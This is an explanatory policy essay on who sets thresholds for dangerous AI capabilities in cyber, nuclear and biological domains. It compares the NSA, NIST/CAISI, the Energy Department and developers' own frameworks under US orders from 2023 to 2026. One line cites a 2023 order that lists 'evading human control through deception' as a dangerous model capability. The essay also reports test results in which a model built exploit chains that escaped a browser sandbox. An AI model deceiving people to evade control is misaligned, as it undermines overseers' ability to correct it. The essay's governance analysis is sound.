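# Who Should Set the Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities: Security Agencies and Civilian Bodies Compared

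## What a capability threshold is and the separate jobs in setting one

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model triggers a duty, a review or a restriction. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can release a model below the threshold like ordinary software, but a model above it may need stronger safeguards first, or the government may get to examine it before customers can use it.

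In the United States, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, responsible for deciding where the threshold for hacking ability falls. The test behind this decision is classified, and developers take part voluntarily. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the decision went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

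Some members of Congress want another arrangement. In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill under which the Commerce Department would write binding rules and the NSA would review the models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bipartisan draft from June would have developers publish their own safety frameworks and submit to audits by independent organisations that Commerce would oversee, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The plans differ on whether testing should be compulsory. They also assign parts of the work to different bodies, and looking at each part separately helps show why that matters.

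### Counting compute and measuring ability

Some government triggers are compute thresholds, which are based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not on what the model can do. The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train as posing systemic risk.

Developers can count training compute easily and forecast it before training ends. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends compute as an initial filter, but warns against basing any release decision on it. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but both links are loose. For example, Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are the same trained model in two configurations (*System Card*, 2026). They used the same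 training compute, but Fable, which is available to the public, blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which is available to vetted users, relaxes some of those blocks.

Capability is a better proxy because it is one step closer to the danger, but somebody has to measure it. It is still a proxy (Fable and Mythos share their underlying ability too), because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

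The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, for example, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in). A cut-off is the lowest score at which a model counts as having crossed the threshold. In an invented example, the cut-off could be solving 15 of 20 such tasks.

The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. A model may miss a cut-off with one try and no tools but clear it with a hundred tries and a debugger. The level of access also affects the score. OpenAI noted in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the cyber results for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reflected a special access tier for security work and not the default version.

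Even careful testers can struggle to measure what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test could not show the upper limit of its ability. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material during training. It therefore built a replacement test from 20 recent, severe flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these flaws than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

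The problem is worse in biology, because the real test would take place in a laboratory. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic admits that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says pre-set capability levels were much vaguer in practice than it had expected.

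### The six jobs

Between a worry about AI and a consequence for a particular model, someone has to do six things:

1. Name the harm. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test; "a criminal group uses the model to shut down hospital networks" is something a tester can work with.
2. Build the test, which means choosing tasks and a scoring rule that track that harm.
3. Set the cut-off.
4. Run the test, with access to the model and enough elicitation to trust a low score.
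5. Attach the consequence: a delay, a smaller circle of users, a government review, or nothing.
6. Check the work, so that someone other than the tester can confirm that the test measured what it was supposed to and that the verdict follows.

One body need not do all six jobs. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would split them between Commerce and the NSA. The executive order is clear about who makes the determination but much less clear about who does the other jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the proper roles of organisations in technical work, such as developing the benchmark, among the questions the order leaves open.

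Dividing the work also makes practical sense. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about society's weak points and who might attack them. Specifying the harm well therefore requires the government's knowledge, while building a test that a modern model can't trivially pass requires much of the company's.

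Building and running a test are mostly technical jobs. If one competent laboratory finds that a model solves 15 of 20 tasks, another using the same set-up should get roughly the same result. The cut-off is also a number, but more testing can't determine whether 15 is too many. That depends on how much extra risk of attack people will accept in exchange for a useful product.

Older industries accept very different levels of risk. US aviation guidance puts the tolerable probability of a failure that prevents safe flight at one in a billion per flight-hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and jurisdiction. Some of that 100,000-fold difference surely reflects how useful each activity is, but weighing usefulness against deaths is itself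 a judgement that whoever sets the threshold must make. They must also decide how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and whether to lean towards false alarms or missed dangers when the evidence is poor.

They propose making this judgement explicit by starting from a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. It might state that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The next step is to map how a model's abilities could lead to that damage. The last is to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. They don't think anyone can estimate AI risks well enough to let the estimates decide a release directly, so everyday release decisions would still depend on the capability threshold. But there would be a record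 of how much risk somebody had agreed to tolerate.

The field has mostly skipped that first step. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), frontier AI organisations usually express the risk they accept through capability thresholds, which leaves the judgement about risk implicit in a description of what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but rarely how likely that harm was.

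The jobs of measuring and judging overlap somewhat. Harder tasks or weaker elicitation make the same cut-off more lenient, so a body that only runs the tests still holds some of the power to decide.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Most capability thresholds in use today come from the companies whose models they apply to. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, built on if-then commitments that require stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU later began requiring developers to publish such frameworks. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues wrote that regulators had yet to use capability thresholds. That is no longer true for cyber, where the NSA has a classified threshold.

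OpenAI calls its top threshold for cyber ability Critical, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. The first is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to be able to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to have done so.

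Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI based its conclusion on these results and the benchmark scores together, and its published account gives no score that marks the line. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide how many systems count as "many" and that Astra's performance was enough. OpenAI also chose the consequence. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then judged its own strengthened safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released the model on 3 September. The company planned to open the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first.

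Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In the June system card for Mythos 5 and *Claude Fable 5*, it had called the same verdict much less clear than for earlier models and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

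The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes in company documents, the level used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and it may be one, but the new wording reads like a higher bar, and it came as the company's models were approaching the threshold.

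The obvious objection to developers setting their own thresholds is that they have a reason to set them just above what their models can do. Koessler and colleagues call this danger motivated reasoning, since companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. Setting the threshold in advance helps, but developers still have some incentive to underestimate the model's capabilities. Outsiders have a limited ability to challenge these judgments. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, for example, assessed Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 from the evidence that Anthropic chose to publish.

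Developers reply that they know their models best. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued in a post quoted in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* that government sees the threats and has the classified systems, while the companies understand the models and how to test them. Lehane has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right, and his claim matches what Koessler and colleagues say about who holds which information. Companies have also sometimes decided against their own interests. OpenAI placed its flagship model above its own highest threshold. Anthropic says that when it has been unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it has applied the stricter safeguards.

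Still, the reply covers less ground than it seems to. It is a good argument for having developers help to build and run the tests. It does nothing for the cut-off, because knowing a model intimately gives a company no special standing to say how much risk everyone else should bear. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, which leaves open which part of which government that should be. The main candidates, and the foreign bodies that make useful comparisons, are these:

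- The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and protects US national-security systems, so it knows hacking from both sides.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids.
- NIST is the civilian measurement and standards body in the Commerce Department.
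- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; CAISSI since a renaming in autumn 2026) is the AI testing centre at NIST, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June, lacked formal authorisation from Congress.
- The Energy Department oversees the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.
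- The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models from inside a civilian ministry.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

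## The 2023 and 2024 US orders: dividing the work by type of danger

The United States first set a compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) describes the order as directing over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 actions. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building the most powerful models. This requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

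Companies above the threshold had to report their training runs and how they secured those runs. They had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) and how they protected the weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The order did not stop companies from releasing models.

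The order used compute as a stand-in for its real target, the "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a large general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Nobody had a test for whether a model met this definition, so the 10^26 figure applied in the meantime. Commerce, a civilian department, had the final authority to replace that figure, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence.

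Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to impose a duty on private companies. The Mercatus Center describes it as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence, and points out that much broader worries drove the order, including discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs. Those worries do not match the law's purpose, though reports about weapons and hacking are closer to national defence than most of the order was. The order's greater weakness was that the next president could cancel it, and the Congressional Research Service records that Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025.

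### What the 2024 memorandum gave to each agency

The 2023 order also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides the testing of advanced models by type of danger.

Clause 3.3(c) made the AI Safety Institute at NIST, now CAISI, the government's main point of contact for developers on model testing. The institute would also lead unclassified testing before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models that act on their own. Clause 3.3(e) gave it 180 days to try to test at least two models before their release and share its findings with the developers and the president's national security adviser. The institute also had to write guidance on how to measure dangerous capabilities.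 The testing was voluntary for companies.

Clause 3.3(f) assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA, while another government body handled unclassified cyber testing. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop fast, systematic tests of how much a model could speed up offensive hacking if misused.

Biden's memorandum assigned nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department, acting mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. The instructions for this work were the most detailed in the memorandum. The NNSA was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and secure ways to bring in companies' models. The department had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It had to test the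 model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after elicitation through fine-tuning (extra training) that might improve its performance.

Clause 3.3(g) put no single agency in charge of the classified work on chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI were to "coordinate to develop a roadmap" within 210 days, in consultation with the Defense Department and others. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results. The Energy Department would set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests.

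A further clause required any agency that tested a model to share the results with CAISI within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. Another made CAISI the usual channel for warning a developer when an agency concluded that its model could significantly harm public safety.

The first testing deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The memorandum is therefore better evidence of how a government might divide this work than of how well that division works in practice.

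The 2024 memorandum stayed in force more than 16 months longer than the 2023 order. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", so the 2024 division of labour is no longer in force. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the old memorandum as outdated and "ideological mandates" as a burden on the adoption of AI.

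The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work. It also calls on the Defense Department, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security. But its public text names no lead for testing models for nuclear, chemical or biological danger, and it isn't addressed to the commerce secretary. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may fill some of these gaps. Trump had signed the order putting the NSA in charge of the cyber threshold three days earlier, so cyber is the only one of these dangers with a publicly named lead. Agencies can still test models without a presidential instruction, and the NNSA had started doing so before the 2024 memorandum existed.

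### The nuclear case

Nuclear weapons provide the best argument for making a specialist agency responsible for a danger, because the law keeps the relevant facts from almost everyone else. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and redefined it in the Act of 1954. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes information that the government has declassified, which *42 U.S.C. § 2162* allows when publication poses no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

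Unlike most secrets, Restricted Data doesn't need an official to classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a classified document. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public material. The Energy Department sued, arguing that the danger lay in bringing certain concepts together for the first time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson think similar reasoning could apply to a language model that assembles a weapon design from public facts. This reading of the law is plausible but not settled, because the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

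This makes it hard for a company to test whether its model could help to build a bomb. The company needs questions whose correct answers are the dangerous facts, and someone who can tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one. Staff without clearances can't see the classified answers, and if they work out correct answers themselves, they might create Restricted Data.

Civilian agencies can maintain this kind of secrecy too, though. In 1946 Congress transferred atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian commission but kept the strict wartime controls on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The Energy Department, which now does the classified testing, is also civilian.

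The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The work took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, and later extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a year of this, the two sides started to build a safeguard. Anthropic describes the process in some detail:

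1. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, starting from examples that the NNSA supplied. This let it test the classifier without showing the government its users' conversations or seeing classified material itself.
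4. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were right. All the errors must therefore have been missed weapons queries, so these queries made up about 73% of the test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. In real use, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones, that rate would produce many false alarms.

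By the time Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was running on a portion of Claude's traffic and had raised some false alarms over conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was switched on. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately worrying, so it is only weak evidence that the classifier would catch a careful spy.

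Anthropic could publish the method and the scores, and it planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its account leaves out the indicators and what the red-teamers learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge. Outsiders can therefore see how well the filter did on its test, but not how dangerous the model would be without the filter, which is what a capability threshold depends on.

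Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes further and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, the classifier has nothing to protect. Morland's article is a reason to doubt this, since the government went to court over a synthesis of largely public material. A model that is good at physics might produce a similar synthesis. But Khlaaf is right that the public has no evidence that Claude can do this, and the people best placed to produce that evidence can't publish it.

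### How far the argument from expertise goes

The argument for dividing the work by type of danger is that different agencies understand different dangers. An agency that knows a field can define the harm precisely, write tasks that track it, and tell whether an answer would work. This argument seems clearly correct for nuclear weapons, but it is only partly correct for cyber. The NSA knows things about foreign attackers that others don't, but many people outside government can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI built a demanding test from recent browser flaws by itself. So it made sense to have CAISI test openly alongside the NSA.

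As with developers, though, expertise doesn't qualify an agency to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the cut-off depends on that decision. The nuclear arrangement avoids much of this problem because Congress has already made most of the judgement, by making weapons information secret unless the government decides that releasing it is safe. Congress has set no comparable default for a model's general skill at hacking or biology. Copying the nuclear arrangement in those fields would give an agency experts on the danger but no agreed limit on how much to accept.

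No agency is the obvious choice to oversee biological dangers. In the 2023 order, Biden asked Homeland Security to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, Energy to build evaluation tools, and Defense to commission a study of biosecurity from the National Academies. He also asked the White House science office for a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The 2024 memorandum made CAISI the lead for unclassified testing but left classified testing to be worked out in a roadmap. One reason for this division is that much of the relevant knowledge is spread across universities, companies and scientific journals, with no counterpart to the nuclear weapons laboratories. The memorandum called for the National Science Foundation to bring research institutions and publishers together to agree on how to publish biological models and data safely.

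Secret testing in biology also carries a diplomatic risk. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons but has renounced biological ones, so a secret government project testing how well an AI can design a pathogen might look to other countries like a weapons programme. The roadmap therefore had to include safeguards to keep others from mistaking evaluations for work on offensive weapons.

The gap matters more because biological misuse is already a concern. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

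Separate agencies can miss a model that poses several dangers at once, even if each agency is capable. Suppose a model falls just short of the cut-offs for both hacking and biology. Neither agency would flag it, but a group could still use it to break into a laboratory's files and then make sense of the pathogen research there. The agencies could also accept more total risk than anyone agreed to. If four agencies each accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in their own field, and those chances are independent, the total is close to 4%. Companies already have to consider the dangers together because they release a whole model. For example, Anthropic considered autonomy, weapons and cyber risks within a single release process for Claude Opus 4.6.

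Developers also complain that, under the 2024 memorandum, a company could have ended up sending the same model to CAISI, the NSA and the NNSA, with different security arrangements for each, and perhaps to a fourth facility for classified biology. Because testing was voluntary, each additional reviewer gave companies another reason to decline.

Specialist agencies may also want to use the models they test. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports a plan to give about 15,000 scientists linked to the laboratories access to OpenAI's models, partly for work on nuclear security. The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic was also partly about deploying Claude safely in top-secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Using a model is a good way for an agency to learn what it can do,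 but also gives the agency a reason to want the model available.

Defenders of the divided system can reply that one civilian contact is enough to coordinate it. CAISI would arrange the voluntary tests, collect every agency's results and pass on the warnings. This is a good answer to the complaint about multiple reviewers, because companies can deal with one office even when several laboratories do the work. It is a weaker answer to the problem of combined dangers. Energy could take 30 days to evaluate a model and another 30 to share the result, and the company might release the model before then. Secrecy rules could keep CAISI from getting the details it would need to see how two dangers combine. No agency has yet assembled expertise in classified biological testing, so CAISI would have none to pass on.

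### Who held each job

Under the 2024 memorandum, the six jobs fell as follows.

| Job | Cyber | Nuclear and radiological | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | The president in broad terms; CAISI and the NSA in detail | The president in broad terms; Energy in detail | The president in broad terms; several agencies in detail |
| Build the test | CAISI (unclassified), NSA (classified) | Energy, through the NNSA | CAISI (unclassified); no single lead for classified tests |
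| Set the cut-off | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Run the test | CAISI and the NSA | Energy, through the NNSA | CAISI; Energy's planned pilot facilities for classified tests |
| Attach the consequence | The developer, after any government advice | The developer, though the Atomic Energy Act also applied | The developer, after any government advice |
| Check the work | No outside body | No outside body | No outside body |

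The nearest thing to a threshold was the instruction to warn a developer when an agency judged that the developer's model could "harm public safety significantly". Biden did not define this with a score or probability, so two agencies could have applied very different standards without either breaking the rules. CAISI and Energy each had to assess their own testing methods and report to the president every year on whether they were adequate.

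## Executive Order 14409: how the NSA came to decide

The 2024 memorandum did not require anyone to set a threshold for any danger. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigned that task for cyber. Section 3(a) makes the assignment in two sentences, and the second is worded so loosely that law firms, reporters and a senator have interpreted it as granting different powers. The Federal Register published the official text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

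### Who builds the benchmark

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to meet its requirements. They are the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director). They must set up and run "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

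While doing this, they must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. NIST can therefore give its views through its parent department, but it has no share in the decision.

Several accounts misstate who must develop the benchmark. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) both include NIST. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also includes NIST and omits Treasury. The Congressional Research Service describes NIST's role correctly elsewhere, but its list of developers replaces Treasury with two White House advisers. Including NIST makes the arrangement look more balanced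 than it is, because it implies that the government's measurement specialists help write the test.

Treasury's place on the list puzzled some people in the industry. One source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) didn't see what expertise the department brought, since CISA and NIST usually lead the government's work on serious software flaws. Treasury does know the threats to banks, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out, but that knowledge is a narrow basis for judging hacking ability in general.

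The next sentence of the order reads, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department. Neither Treasury nor Commerce is on this second list. So the benchmark's builders must hear from NIST while they design it, but the NSA's director can make the determination without consulting NIST.

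### What the director determines

"Such a determination" could mean the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. In the earlier invented benchmark of 20 tasks, the threshold would be the cut-off of 15.

The threshold is the more natural reading grammatically, because it is the only thing the preceding sentence requires anyone to determine. On this reading, which Tom's Hardware adopted, the director chooses the 15. Applying it to a model is then close to arithmetic, and another agency could do it. Clause 3(b) fits this fairly well, since it has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an agency. The director would decide how much risk to accept, while Treasury and CISA would help build the test but have no vote on the cut-off. That is a little odd, since the first sentence includes them among the officials who determine the threshold.

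Other readers think the director decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold. They include the National Law Review, the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and Hickok (2026) in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The words "such a determination" do suggest a decision made repeatedly. On this reading, Treasury, the NSA and CISA would choose the 15 together, and the director would apply an agreed standard to each model.

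If the benchmark produces a single score, the NSA director has little discretion. But the order calls for a benchmarking "process", which could include expert judgement as well as scores. OpenAI used both to reach its verdict on Astra, and an NSA director who did the same could have a great deal of discretion even without setting the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the phrase to cover both decisions. If that is right, the director could see a model score 14, decide that 14 is worrying enough, and lower the cut-off without outsiders being able to tell.

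Senator Ted Budd read the order as giving the NSA's director a much smaller power. In a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) described the agencies as setting the threshold together and the director as deciding when to share assessments with developers. This reading is hard to get from the wording. The order does leave sharing to what is "appropriate", but "determination" more naturally refers to the verb "determine" than to a passing phrase about sharing.

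The threshold reading fits the grammar best, but the combined reading is probably the safest guide to practice. The director sets the secret cut-off and leads an agency that helped to build the test. That makes the director the obvious person to ask whether a model has crossed the cut-off, and the text doesn't prohibit the director from answering.

### The voluntary framework and its 30 days

The same three departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

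Many summaries, including IBM's and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), describe this as access before release or before public release. But the 30 days are counted back from release to partners, which can be much earlier. Suppose a developer plans to open a model to banks and hospitals on 1 March and to everyone on 1 May. The government's access could begin on 30 January, 91 days before the public gets the model. If the developer skips the partner stage, there is no obvious date to count back from. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers one week still fits the order's wording.

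The partner stage exists because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them, if the hospital gets the model before attackers do. Section 2 therefore directs CISA to help agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. The "covered" label marks a model both as dangerous and as one that defenders should have early.

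The framework's access clause applies to covered models, but the government can't tell whether an unreleased model is covered without access to test it. Presumably a developer supplies the model when it asks for a verdict. The order sets no time limit for this earlier step. It mentions protections for confidentiality and intellectual property only in the access clause, so developers would have to negotiate them separately for the first test.

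Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that only half of the arrangement is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). He is right about released models. The benchmarking clause covers "AI models" in general, so the NSA could test a released model as an ordinary customer and designate it without the developer's consent. His point is weaker for unreleased models, because the NSA has very little to test if the developer doesn't share the model.

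### What leverage remains over a release

Clause 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This is narrower than the explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing that the National Law Review describes, because it only stops agencies from relying on section 3 to create a licence. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves, and Congress can still pass a licensing law.

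The release decision therefore stays with the developer. Before the signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the draft would postpone deciding what to do if vetting showed that a model was dangerous. The signed order also leaves this undecided. According to the Brennan Center's analysis, the developer could apparently go ahead with the release if the 30 days run out with the tests unfinished or the two sides still arguing about a fix.

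In practice, a developer might hesitate to stay out of the voluntary scheme. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models, without waiting for the NSA's benchmark. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to partners the government had approved. OpenAI objected that this approach wasn't sustainable, and the model later became widely available. Ropes & Gray says pressure could also build more slowly, because customers and courts may start to treat a voluntary scheme as the normal standard of care once most competitors take part.

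Choosing the trusted partners also gives officials leverage, because early access to the strongest model is valuable and the order sets no criteria for who gets it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that the government could use this leverage against companies that have fallen out with the administration. The Defense Department had already acted against Anthropic in another setting, labelling it a supply-chain risk in February after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional.

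That ruling also shows the limits of section 5(c), under which the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If the NSA misreads "determination" or skips a consultation, a developer can't sue under the order, but it can still bring claims under the Constitution or a statute, as Anthropic did. However, Anthropic knew why the Pentagon had acted, while a developer contesting a classified designation may not even know its score.

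The order places no legal restrictions on a covered model, but the designation gives officials who have powers over its developer a reason to use them.

### From Mythos to the signing

The order began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could repair them. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic delayed a general release and gave about 150 cyber-defence organisations early access so they could start patching. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a second source of alarm in Washington. The administration had taken office promising light regulation and had cut CISA's staff and funding, so it was poorly prepared to respond.

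Officials soon disagreed over who should evaluate such models. In May, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported that the administration was "sharply split" between Commerce officials and national security aides, and quoted one person who called the dispute a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon.

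On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. A few days later it deleted the announcement. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for this because the agreements would conflict with the order Trump was about to sign. Meanwhile, the NSA was already testing Mythos, according to several people cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

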